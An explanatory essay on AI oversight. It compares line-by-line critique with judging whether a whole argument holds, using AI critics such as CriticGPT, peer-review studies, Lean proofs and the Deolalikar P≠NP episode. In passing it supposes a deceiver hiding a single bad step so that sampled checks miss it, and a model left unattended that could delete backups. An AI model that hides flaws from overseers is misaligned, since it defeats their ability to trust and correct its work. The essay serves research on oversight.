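# Checking each line versus judging the whole argument in AI oversight

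## What is the difference between checking each line and judging the whole argument?

People who supervise AI systems often have to decide whether a long piece of work is sound, such as a mathematical proof, a research paper, a program, a plan, or a written case that some system is safe to use. A reviewer can check whether each sentence or step is right, which is line-by-line critique. A reviewer can also judge whether the parts together establish the overall conclusion. The two methods usually lead to the same verdict. The verdicts differ when every line is acceptable but the conclusion still does not follow, or when some line is wrong but nothing important depends on it. AI systems now do a good deal of this reviewing, and people disagree about whether they are equally good at both.

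### Why overseers need help

The overseer of an AI system is the person, or the trusted system, responsible for deciding whether its output is acceptable. Much of the overseer's difficulty today is the volume of output. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield expect the quantity of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also cite an OpenAI researcher, posting under the name roon, who said that staff now have little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first has produced, whereas people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

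Careful reading is slow even when the work is short. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI had contractors with a median of five years' Python experience review brief pieces of AI-written code, and the median review took around fifty minutes.

At the far end are outputs that nobody could read in any reasonable time. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every deduction. Lean's developers and users certified it as correct a day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge published no version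 in ordinary language. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of such a version at 60,000 pages. (Alpöge had first said over 250,000, which he later admitted was a joke.)

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not reliably check unaided. Researchers differ over what makes the checking hard. Dario Amodei and colleagues, who posed the problem in 2016, stressed that a small amount of human attention has to cover a lot of work. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues emphasized that AI systems may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also emphasizes this gap in ability, describing techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones. A long argument can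 be hard to check for both reasons.

One such method is to give the overseer a critic, a model or person that points out flaws in a piece of work. The judge is whoever gives the verdict after reading the work and any critiques of it. This is sometimes the overseer and sometimes another model that reports to the overseer. CriticGPT, built by McAleese and colleagues, is a typical AI critic. It receives a question and an answer, and it returns comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the answer. A critic can miss real flaws or criticize things that are fine, and researchers measure these errors separately. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic finds, and precision is the share of its criticisms that are sound.

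The more elaborate forms of scalable oversight are still experimental, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading lab using them in production. But Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, counts plain automated review among the safeguards at the company's present stage of AI adoption.

Flaws that reviewers miss can also affect an AI system's later work, because many systems learn from human ratings of their answers. If raters consistently overlook some type of flaw, training can push a system toward work that contains it. McAleese and colleagues worry about this, and they add that a critic meant to remove some human biases may introduce consistent biases of its own.

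### Local errors and structural flaws

In logic, an argument has premises, a conclusion, and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes a good argument as one whose premises are true, or at least acceptable, and whose conclusion follows from them. A long argument is made of shorter ones, with the conclusion of one becoming a premise of the next, and there may be hundreds of premises before the main conclusion.

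A local error is one that a reader can see from a single step or passage and its immediate context. McAleese and colleagues illustrate CriticGPT with a program that should open a file only if it sits inside a folder called "safedir". The program tests whether the file's full address begins with the text "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that test and objected that a folder with a similar name would also pass, as "/safedir2" would. A reader can confirm the objection from the task and a line or two of code.

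A structural flaw is a fault that no single passage shows, because it lies in how parts of an argument relate or in what the argument leaves out. Some bad inferences are local errors. For example, anyone can see in one place that "all animals are mammals" does not follow from "all mammals are animals". A false premise can also be a structural flaw, as when a false figure in a paper looks ordinary until someone compares it with another figure twenty pages later.

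McAleese and colleagues wrote that their work on CriticGPT had not investigated complex bugs that spread across many lines of a program and have no simple explanation. When OpenAI announced the system, it said the work dealt with errors that can be pointed out in one place, and that dispersed errors would have to be addressed later.

### A safety argument in six sentences

Suppose a developer wants to let a model run its servers and gives an overseer the argument in the left column below. The right column contains comments from a careful critic who checks each line and has access to the developer's files.

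| The argument | The critic's comment |
|---|---|
| 1. We gave the model 200 tests, each with an opportunity to do something harmful. | Correct. The files contain 200 tests, and each has such an opportunity. |
| 2. Every test was a customer-support chat, in which the model could only write replies. | Correct. This matches the files. |
| 3. The model passed all 200 tests. | Correct. The log shows 200 passes. |
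| 4. Two people read every transcript and agreed with the scores. | Correct. Both reviewers signed the record. |
| 5. A model that failed one test in fifty would have less than a 2% chance of passing all 200. | Correct. 0.98 to the power of 200 is about 0.018, or 1.8%. |
| 6. The model is therefore safe to run our servers overnight with nobody watching. | A low failure rate is a reason to call a model safe. The word "safe" could use a definition. |

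These comments are all fair. A fussier critic might add that the arithmetic assumes the tests are independent, so 200 near-copies of one chat would show much less. That is also a good criticism, but it still concerns only one sentence.

The tests took place in support chats, but the conclusion is about servers. In a support chat, the worst the model can do is write a bad reply. On the servers, it can delete data, change permissions or switch off the backups, and it has all night to do so. The sentence about the 200 clean chats is true, and developers have to test somewhere. The conclusion might also be reasonable if 200 tests on servers supported it. To find the flaw, a reader has to compare the two sentences and notice that nothing in the argument connects the results in chats to what the model would do on servers.

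Argument reconstruction is one way to make the gap visible. It means restating an argument's conclusion, premises and links of support before judging whether they hold together. Informal logicians call a similar procedure "standardizing", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes in it both throwing out digressions and recognizing components that the arguer never expressed. Here the result is short:

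- Premise: the model did no harm in 200 support chats.
- Intermediate conclusion: the model rarely does harm in support chats.
- Unstated premise: a model that rarely does harm in support chats will rarely do harm when it runs servers unattended.
- Conclusion: the model is safe to run the servers unattended.

A line-by-line critic can attack an unstated premise only after somebody has written it down, because until then there is no line to check.

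Whether a flaw is local or structural depends on how much a reader has to take in to see it, not on where a reviewer would attach the comment. Here the comment would probably go on the word "therefore" in the last sentence, but that doesn't make the flaw local. The distinction matters little in a six-sentence argument, because every sentence is immediate context for the others. But if the support chats were on page 3 and the servers on page 90, a reviewer who works passage by passage could approve both pages without ever comparing them. So the boundary between local and structural is a matter of degree, and it depends on how much of the work the reviewer holds in view at once.

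Mathematicians who use proof checkers have had to separate the question of whether each line is valid from the question of whether the whole argument proves what it claims to. Lean can confirm very reliably that each deduction is valid, but that doesn't establish that the final theorem is the one the author claims to have proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, advises readers to run several tests on AI-generated Lean code before they trust it. The Lean and Mathlib communities applied the post's four criteria to the Riemann proof: the formal statement of the hypothesis is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. To check that the code proved the correct statement, they put the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge's theorem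 matched it exactly. An argument in ordinary prose can't be checked this way, because the reader must first work out exactly what the conclusion is.

### Where a flaw is visible and how much damage it does

People often confuse where a flaw is visible with how much damage it does, perhaps because "local" sounds like "minor" and "structural" sounds like "serious". A flaw is local if a reader can see it in one place, and structural if a reader can see it only across several. A flaw of either kind is repairable if the author can fix the argument and keep its conclusion, and fatal if not.

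A wrong sign is about as local as an error can be, but it can invalidate a whole proof. If the argument needs some quantity to shrink and the corrected sign makes it grow, every later step that depends on it fails too. According to Xena, three of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 have since been retracted because of a sign error.

But a gap between sections can be trivial to fix. For example, a proof might establish a preliminary result for whole numbers from 1 upward in section 2, then apply it to 0 in section 7. Neither section looks wrong by itself. If the result is also true for 0, the author can add a line saying so, and the theorem still holds.

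The six-sentence safety argument is harder to classify. As written, it gives the conclusion almost no support. The developer could build a copy of the servers and run 200 new tests there. If the model passed them all, the conclusion would stand and have better evidence. But if the model deleted the backups in the third test, the argument could not be repaired. How serious a flaw is can therefore depend on facts that a reader can't learn from the argument.

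This affects how to interpret experiments. Suppose a study sorts flaws into minor and major ones, and an AI critic finds more of the minor ones. The critic may have trouble with flaws that are spread over several places, or the major flaws may have been subtler, and the results would not show which explanation is right. A fairer comparison would use flaws that are about equally damaging and subtle, and vary only how much of the text a reviewer has to consider together.

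### The claim in dispute

The claim is that AI critics are good at finding local errors and poor at finding structural flaws, and there are some reasons to expect this. A critic that attaches every comment to a quotation will struggle to report an omission, because there is nothing to quote. Training may also contribute. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from contractors who edited a bug into a short piece of code and then described it, which seems likely to favor bugs with a specific location. *ProReviewer* (2026), a paper on automated peer review, also starts from the observation that AI reviewers often miss logical errors, although a logical error may be local.

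There are also reasons to doubt the claim. A language model can take in a fairly long text at once, and comparing page 3 with page 90 may be easier for it than for a tired human. In one case study from *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, the AI excelled at checking equations, which fits the claim, but it also raised limitations of scope that the human reviewers had largely neglected.

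The claim is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI critics find fewer structural flaws than local errors of similar difficulty, or that they fall further behind human experts on structural flaws than on local errors. Suppose a critic finds 80% of the local errors in a set of papers and 40% of the structural flaws, while experts who read the same papers find 80% and 20%. The claim is true of this critic in the first sense but false in the second, and an overseer should still use the critic because it matches the experts on local errors and finds twice as many structural flaws.

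## How can an argument fail when every line looks right?

How many structural flaws a critic finds depends partly on which ones it faces. To spot a contradiction, a reader has to compare two passages. To notice a missing fact, the reader may need to know something that appears nowhere in the text. Most structural flaws belong to one of these kinds:

- An omitted premise or fact: a report recommends a drug because it lowered blood pressure in 400 patients, and leaves out that 30 of them developed kidney failure.
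- Two distant statements that conflict: page 4 of a study states that no student saw the exam questions in advance, and page 61 thanks the students for helping to write them.
- A term whose meaning shifts: chapter 1 of a plan counts files as "backed up" once a copy exists, but chapter 5 assumes that somebody has tried restoring every "backed up" file.
- Circular support: a historian dates a letter to 1820 because it mentions a certain bridge, and forty pages later dates the bridge to 1820 because the letter mentions it.
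- A conclusion broader than its evidence: a model behaves well in support chats, and its developer concludes that it can safely run servers.
- Selective evidence: a company runs twelve trials of a product and describes, accurately, the three that went well.
- An argument that would also prove something false: a gambler calls a coin biased because the exact sequence he saw in 20 tosses had less than a one-in-a-million chance, which is true of every sequence from a fair coin.

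These kinds of failure overlap. Selective evidence is a form of omission, and an extra premise would often close the gap between narrow evidence and a broad conclusion. An argument that proves too much must also contain some other flaw, possibly a local one. Noticing that an argument proves too much is useful because a reader can learn that the flaw exists before knowing where it is.

### The arithmetic of long arguments

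Suppose an argument needs all n of its steps to hold, and each is sound with probability p, independently of the others. The whole argument is then sound with probability pⁿ. If each of 100 steps is 99% likely to be sound, that probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The argument probably fails somewhere, even though a reader would be right to trust any one step. If each step is 99.9% likely to be sound, the probability for the whole argument rises to about 0.90.

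Even a low error rate per step can produce a lot of faulty work. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport estimates that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect proofs or theorems. He bases this on the mathematician George Bergman's reviews of papers he had read closely. If a typical paper had 100 independent steps, an error rate of 0.4% per step would leave about a third of papers with at least one error.

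Real errors are seldom independent. An author who misunderstands a definition may misuse it thirty times. For a given accuracy per step, this clustering makes the whole argument more likely to be sound than if errors were independent, because the errors are concentrated in fewer arguments. If all 100 steps are either right together or wrong together, the argument is as reliable as a single step, at 99%. If no two errors ever occur in the same argument, the steps' chances of failure add up. So without knowing how the errors are related, we can only say that an argument with 100 steps at 99% each has between a 0% and 99% chance of being sound. For steps at 99.9%, the range is 90% to 99.9%.

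Correlation has the opposite effect when an author offers several separate arguments for one conclusion. Suppose there are three, each with the 37% chance of being sound from the example above. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. If all three also rely on one set of measurements that has a 20% chance of being wrong, the figure drops to about 60%, and adding more arguments from the same measurements can't raise it above 80%.

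The same applies to reviewers. If two critics each miss 30% of flaws independently, only 9% will get past both, but two copies of one model may well miss the same 30%.

An overseer who can't read everything might check a random sample of steps. Inspecting k of n steps finds a single bad one with probability k/n, so ten checks in a 100-step argument find it 10% of the time. Sampling works much better on sloppy work. If ten of the 100 steps are bad, ten checks find at least one about 67% of the time. But one bad step can ruin an argument, and someone trying to deceive the overseer would include only one, or write the argument so that nobody could locate it.

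Conflicts between statements are even harder to find by sampling, because the sample has to include both statements. One hundred statements make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If exactly one pair conflicts, a random sample of ten statements includes both members of that pair less than 1% of the time, and a sample of fifty includes both about a quarter of the time.

Reading the argument in sections doesn't solve this. If a reviewer divides the 100 statements into ten sections of ten and studies each section perfectly, but never compares sections, the reviewer has covered 450 pairs, or 9% of the total. Doubling the length of the argument roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Nobody needs to compare them all, since most statements are unrelated and a good reader remembers the ones that might matter later. Omissions can't be counted at all, because there is no end to the things an argument leaves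 out.

### When checking each line is enough

Line-by-line checking can still be enough if the argument states all its premises, uses each term with one meaning throughout, and concludes with exactly what the reader wants to know. Each step must also follow a rule that never leads from true statements to a false one. Then, if the premises are true, every line that follows is true, including the last.

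Under these conditions, structural flaws can't make the argument fail. Circular support is impossible if each step may use only earlier lines. An omitted fact can't overturn the conclusion, because the rules guarantee the conclusion whatever else is true. If two lines conflict, at least one premise must be false, and a reader who checks the premises may find it.

Most reasoning outside mathematics relies on weaker rules, in which true premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, a drug's success in lowering blood pressure in 400 patients is a good reason to prescribe it. Suppose the drug also damages the kidneys. The claim about blood pressure is still true, but the kidney damage outweighs it, and nobody could have discovered that by examining the original step more carefully.

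Mathematicians can also go wrong when they leave the rules implicit. *Making Reasoning Obviously Locally Correct*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from a well-known false proof. Let x = y. Multiply both sides by x to get x² = xy, subtract y² to get x² − y² = xy − y², and factor to get (x + y)(x − y) = y(x − y). Cancel x − y from both sides to leave x + y = y. Since x = y, this means 2y = y, so 2 = 1.

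The cancellation looks like ordinary algebra, but it is wrong because the opening line makes x − y zero. The essay then tries to justify each step of the proof with an axiom. The relevant axiom allows division only by nonzero numbers, so the author must first prove that x − y isn't zero, and gets stuck.

The essay's other example is a naming rule from the programmer Joel Spolsky. Text that a visitor types into a website may contain malicious code, so a program has to encode the text before displaying it. The text might enter the program in one file and reach the screen in another written months later. Spolsky's rule is to start the name of every variable holding raw text with "us", for unsafe, and every variable holding encoded text with "s". A line that copies a "us" variable straight into an "s" variable is then visibly wrong, even to someone who has seen nothing else in the program.

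Both methods turn a structural flaw into a local error by making the author record, at each line, what that line depends on from elsewhere. Spolsky's rule does this for one type of bug, and only while every programmer follows it. A formal proof in Lean does it for every deduction, so people mainly need to check that the formal theorem is the intended one.

Ordinary prose seldom comes close to that standard. Writers leave out premises they expect readers to share, words like "safe" and "effective" change meaning along the way, and most of the inferences are only probable. Writing everything out has a drawback too. One commenter on the LessWrong essay suspected that, without a machine to do the checking, people are more likely to spot an error in a vague proof than in pages of symbols, because they lose concentration reading the symbols.

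### Testing an argument on a case with a known answer

A reader can sometimes show that an argument is wrong without checking its steps. In an essay on errors in mathematical papers, the mathematician Terence Tao distinguishes "local" errors, where a particular step fails, from "global" errors, which concern the argument as a whole. One way to detect a global error is to ask what else the argument would prove. If the same reasoning would establish a statement that mathematicians know to be false, it contains a mistake somewhere.

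Another commenter on the LessWrong essay suggested a small version of this test for the false proof that 2 = 1. With x = y = 1 in every line, the first false line is x + y = y, which becomes 2 = 1, so the cancellation just before it must be bad. The test is quick but can miss the bad step. With x = y = 0, the same line becomes 0 = 0, and no line is false until the last, which comes from dividing by y. Such a test can prove an argument wrong, but passing it is little evidence that the argument is right.

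### Deolalikar's attempt to prove that P does not equal NP

The best-known use of this test came in August 2010, when Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, announced a proof that P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For example, it is easy to check that 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other, but nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying all the possible ones, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The blog post describes P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ.

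Deolalikar emailed his manuscript of about 100 pages to a few experts on August 7. Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review* reports that Stephen Cook, who first formulated the question, considered it a relatively serious claim. Over the next week, about a dozen leading researchers dropped their other projects to examine it, mostly in the comments on computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog.

The proof was about k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets every condition on a list. Each condition names k variables and a desired value for each, and at least one of them must have its desired value. With the right number of random conditions, the solutions form an enormous number of clusters that lie far apart. Deolalikar argued that fast algorithms are too limited to produce a solution space this complicated. If that were right, k-SAT would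 be outside P, and since k-SAT is in NP, P and NP would differ.

Cristopher Moore, who studies the statistics of such problems, compared k-SAT with a similar problem called XOR-SAT in a comment on *Issues In The Proof That P≠NP* (Lipton and Regan, 2010). In XOR-SAT, each condition requires an odd or even number of certain variables to be true. The conditions therefore form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly by eliminating one variable at a time. Yet random XOR-SAT has clusters very similar to those in k-SAT, so the clusters alone don't show that a problem is hard.

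Moore could raise this objection even though he said, "I can't pretend to understand the logic part of his proof". In *The ethics of scientific betting*, a commenter on a post by Scott Aaronson asked more simply why one can't take the proof and replace k-SAT with XOR-SAT everywhere, as in a word processor. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, had promised Deolalikar $200,000 if the proof won the million-dollar prize for the problem. He thought that anyone who had really proved the theorem could answer the question immediately.

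Aaronson's *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* lists this test first, and he was fairly sure it had refuted every attempt he had ever seen. Some of his other signs also concern the whole paper. For instance, a real proof should imply the weaker results that researchers have already established, and it would be strange if it yielded no new partial results on the way to such a difficult theorem.

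Deolalikar had a possible answer. The solutions to an XOR-SAT problem are related by linear equations, whereas those of random k-SAT presumably are not, and at least one participant thought this difference might save the method. But Deolalikar's paper dismissed XOR-SAT with a remark about "the number of independent parameters" that Moore couldn't understand. The test had shown which question Deolalikar needed to answer, but the paper was too vague for anyone to be certain that he couldn't answer it.

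The computer scientist Ryan Williams found an example that was harder to get around. In the comments on Lipton's *An Update On Vinay Deolalikar’s “Proof”* (2010), he considers the problem of deciding whether a formula is satisfied when every variable is false. This is trivial, because a computer only has to try that one assignment. But the formulas for which the answer is yes can have solution spaces about as complicated as any. If a difficult formula has a solution, one can swap the meanings of true and false for each variable that the solution makes true. Setting every variable to false then satisfies the new formula, and the distances between solutions are the same as before. So a complicated solution space can't by itself make a problem hard. Williams had acknowledged earlier that objections like this did not show where the proof failed.

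Neil Immerman, an expert on the branch of logic that Deolalikar used, identified two such places in a letter that Lipton published in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?* (2010). Deolalikar had translated fast algorithms into a logical language that builds up an answer in stages, and he needed each stage to depend only on small neighborhoods of the problem. He asserted that no stage depends on the order in which the variables are listed, because the final answer doesn't. Immerman gave a counterexample that starts with only which item comes directly after which and doubles the distance covered at each stage. For n items, the complete order emerges after about log n stages, and every stage contains information about that order.

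Deolalikar also asserted that each stage need only build a set of single items, never a set of pairs or larger groups. Immerman replied that the language could not express every fast algorithm under that restriction. At best, then, Deolalikar had shown that a limited class of algorithms can't solve k-SAT. Another commenter added that a language with both restrictions can't express a solution to XOR-SAT. This explains the result of Moore's test. The method would have made XOR-SAT look hard because it left out the algorithms that solve it. A third participant remarked that the error started in the logic and that comparisons with easy problems had exposed it indirectly.

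Close reading began early in this case. Three of the four main objections that Lipton and Regan listed on August 9 concerned the logic. But these were mostly doubts about whether the details were sufficient, and specialists did not turn them into a clear verdict until August 12.

The writing in Deolalikar's paper made it harder to check. The logician Alasdair Urquhart (2010), in *P NP buzz*, judged that at least 75% of the paper was general remarks or known material, and that this part was fine. But in the section with the proof, he found no clear definition of the key concept and no proof of the crucial proposition. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo complained in the comments on Lipton's *Update on Deolalikar’s Proof that P≠NP* (2010) that the paper had no series of lemmas (intermediate results) for readers to verify or disprove. Readers were instead discussing what passages might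 mean, and they rejected a passage only if no possible reading of it was valid.

By September, Deolalikar said he had fixed every issue and sent a revised version to a journal. Lipton had heard that a full draft might reach 200 or 300 pages. More detail could have repaired a gap in the logic, but it would not have answered Williams's objection as long as the proof depended on how complicated the solution space was. Deolalikar also needed to identify a property that k-SAT has and the easy problems lack.

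## How do human experts check long arguments, and what do they miss?

Few arguments get as much expert attention as Deolalikar's did. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight people who work for publishers. Journals usually ask only one referee to check a paper's proofs, and his interviewees said that refereeing a paper takes them about eight to ten hours on average. Reviewers in other fields report two to six hours. Anyone judging an AI critic should compare it with these referees rather than with a reader who misses nothing.

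### Planted errors in medical papers

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by inserting known flaws into a piece of work and counting how many each reviewer finds. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Nobody found more than five (Peer Review Congress, *1997 Abstracts*).

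Baxt and colleagues, also in 1998, tested reviewers with a fictitious manuscript containing deliberate errors. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports that 68% of the reviewers did not realize that the manuscript's results failed to support its conclusions.

The BMJ, a general medical journal, ran a larger experiment. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, chose three published papers on randomized trials of ways to organize clinical work and put nine major and five minor errors into each. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, report that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Individual reviewers differed widely,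 and *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper.

About 32% of Baxt's reviewers noticed a flaw in the overall inference, while the BMJ's reviewers found 29% to 33% of major errors of all kinds, and Godlee's found about 25% of the weaknesses. These figures give no reason to think that people are worse at noticing an unsupported conclusion than a faulty method. But the studies used different manuscripts and reviewers, and the flaw in Baxt's manuscript may have been unusually obvious.

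In all three papers, the error the BMJ's reviewers caught most often was biased randomization, where the way of assigning patients lets the groups differ from the start, as when a doctor chooses who gets the new treatment. It is a serious error, and a local one, since a reader can usually see it in the methods section. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. To find those, a reviewer presumably has to know something that the paper leaves out.

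Contradictions may be even harder to catch. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites a result from an editorial, in which 260 readers of a clinical trial report missed 95% of its 39 discrepancies. Readers may miss contradictions because they would have to compare so many pairs of statements. But the distance between conflicting figures can't be the whole explanation if some of them were close together.

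The most direct evidence that human reviewers prefer details comes from *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, in which Arthur rated the reviews of 12 articles from July 2021 on a five-point scale. The median was 4.5 for dealing with errors inside the study, and only 2 for questioning the ideas behind it, such as whether a diagnosis is a sensible category or a treatment works the way its advocates believe. This evidence is weak because nobody had planted any flaws, so nobody knows how many there were to find, and because Arthur's criteria for a high score on the underlying ideas were demanding. For instance, he wanted reviewers to watch for circular reasoning in the choice of outcomes.

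### When an error count understates a reviewer

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, once reviewed a BMJ paper without knowing that the editors had inserted eight errors. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she recalls telling them that the paper would probably never be publishable. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but they never asked her to. She would have scored at most three out of eight, but her review gave an editor enough to decide whether to publish.

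The BMJ's larger experiment also suggests that reviewers can reach a good verdict without listing most of the errors. On the second paper, reviewers with no training reported an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, yet 76% recommended rejection, which Schroter and colleagues considered the right decision. The researchers acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to recommend rejecting a paper.

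However, all three test papers were bad, so a reviewer who rejects everything would have made the right recommendation every time. To tell good judgment from general harshness, the journal would also have needed to send the same reviewers some sound papers, count how many they rejected, and measure the precision of their criticisms.

Before the second paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop, and others received a package to study at home. The workshop group then found an average of 2.96 major errors and the home-study group 3.14, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. The home-study group also recommended rejection more often, at 92%. On the third paper, about six months later, the trained groups' lead in finding errors was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of training for peer reviewers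 and concluded that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

### How students and mathematicians read a short proof

Proofs are a different kind of test because a reader can in principle decide whether a short proof is valid without outside facts. In 2003, Selden and Selden asked eight undergraduates to judge four purported proofs in number theory. Without help, the students did no better than chance.

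Some students accept an argument that proves the converse of the theorem. For example, a theorem might say that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. A proof that starts with n = 3m and concludes that n² = 9m² is a multiple of 3 has no incorrect lines, but it assumes what the theorem was supposed to establish. A reader who compares the proof with the theorem can find this structural flaw in a moment. Powers and colleagues found in 2010 that some students had missed this kind of flaw because they hadn't read the theorem before trying to understand the proof.

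In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians as they judged six short purported proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on "surface features", such as algebraic notation. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighboring lines more often.

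Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were working out why each line followed from the ones before. Authors often leave this reason, called a warrant, unstated. The reader then has to notice that the step needs a warrant, guess which one the author had in mind, and decide whether it is true. So line-by-line critique involves checking the warrants as well as the lines. A critic that checks whether each equation is true, but not how it follows from the previous one, is reading more like the undergraduates.

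Mathematicians don't always agree on whether a proof is valid. When Weber gave the Seldens' four proofs to eight mathematicians in 2008, they were unanimous about only two. One mathematician dissented on another, and two dissented on the last. Inglis and Alcock also found disagreement about short proofs. Researchers who test AI critics against a single expert's verdict will therefore sometimes mark a critic wrong when most experts would agree with it.

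### Do experts skim for structure first?

Weber and Mejía-Ramos describe two ways of reading a proof. Readers can zoom in, going line by line and filling in the missing reasons, or zoom out, grouping the lines into a few large steps and asking whether those steps together imply the theorem. Several of the mathematicians Weber interviewed in 2008 said they zoom out first to understand the structure, then go back for the details. In a later survey, 92% of mathematicians agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line.

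None of Weber's participants skimmed the whole proof before checking it in detail when he asked them to judge proofs while thinking aloud. Inglis and Alcock's 2012 eye-movement recordings showed no sign of skimming first either. The mathematicians they recorded typically didn't look at the last line of a proof until about halfway through their reading time.

Weber and Mejía-Ramos objected in 2013 that this average hid a lot of variation. For one proof, they calculated that half of the mathematicians had finished a first read-through within the first 30% of their time. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* that a single early glance at the last line doesn't mean someone has read the whole proof. One mathematician's gaze landed there after 0.6% of the reading time and didn't return until 51%. The mathematician had read the proof more or less in order, and the early glance was probably a head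 movement or a blink.

That proof had only eight lines, so there wasn't much to skim. In *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018), ten mathematicians each chose a research paper they had been planning to read, between 4 and 53 pages long. None started with a skim, which the researchers defined as the reader's attention reaching the last third of the paper within the first third of the session. Five read roughly in order from beginning to end, and three did the same but then reread some sections. Of the remaining two, one got stuck near the start because he hadn't understood the introduction, and the other took so many notes that he spent much of the session looking away from the screen.

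The survey asked only whether skimming a paper first was "not uncommon", so a mathematician who skims half of the time could honestly agree. If ten such people took part in an experiment, the chance that none of them would skim is still only about one in a thousand. Assuming that 92% of mathematicians skim every paper first would overstate the conflict, because the chance of finding ten in a row who didn't would then be about one in a hundred billion.

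The participants were supposed to read as if they were writing a short summary of the paper, not checking it for errors. This may not matter much, since *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences between the eye movements of people reading proofs for those two purposes. A more serious problem is that it is unclear what mathematicians mean by "skim". Inglis and Alcock suggest that an entire session, which lasted 17 to 65 minutes, might count as a skim. That is plausible if a careful referee takes a whole working day.

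Eye movements also can't show whether experts think about structure, because a mathematician who reads every line in order may still be building an outline and comparing each new step with it. The recordings are mainly evidence against the idea that experts need a separate first pass to think about structure.

### How referees check a mathematics paper

Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees began by saying they don't referee a paper line by line. One said that a reader who did so "won't see the woods for the trees". He instead looks for the skeleton of the argument and sorts the steps into those he could probably do himself, which he may never check, and those he has no idea how to do. Another said he might open a 70-page paper at page 37, because he has worked on the problem and knows where the difficulty must be.

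Referees also look closely at anything suspicious, such as a result that seems too strong or methods that seem too weak to prove it. Moore raised a similar doubt about Deolalikar's proof when he compared k-SAT with an easier problem. The writing itself can also raise suspicion. One interviewee wants to check every word when an author suddenly gives less detail than before.

These methods save time, but they leave some passages almost unread. One referee admitted that he had read the first part of a 34-page paper very carefully and then believed the second part because it was plausible. Referees may also read less carefully when they trust the author, although several said they do so only on subjects the author knows well. In a survey of 13 editors by Geist and colleagues in 2010, only half expected referees to verify every detail of a proof.

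The interviews are self-reports, and the dispute over skimming shows that mathematicians' descriptions of their own reading can be unreliable. But Greiffenhagen also collected about 100 technical referee reports, which show what referees told editors at the time. Most reports list typos and trivial mistakes. They seldom identify an outright error that invalidates the result. More often, the referee can't see how the author gets from one statement to the next, and calls this a gap.

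A gap in a proof may be harmless, since mathematicians leave out routine steps on purpose to keep proofs short enough to follow. One referee returned to a revised paper and wrote that he was no longer sure why he had objected to the proof. Other gaps are serious. While Nick Katz was refereeing Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he often emailed Wiles questions, most of which Wiles could answer easily. But one question exposed a fundamental flaw that Katz had missed when he sat through a course of lectures on the proof.

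A referee can ask how one step follows from another without knowing whether the step is false. The author then has to supply the reason, and both of them can examine it. Similarly, a good question from an AI critic about a missing link may be as valuable as a confident claim that a step is wrong, although many error counts would not include it.

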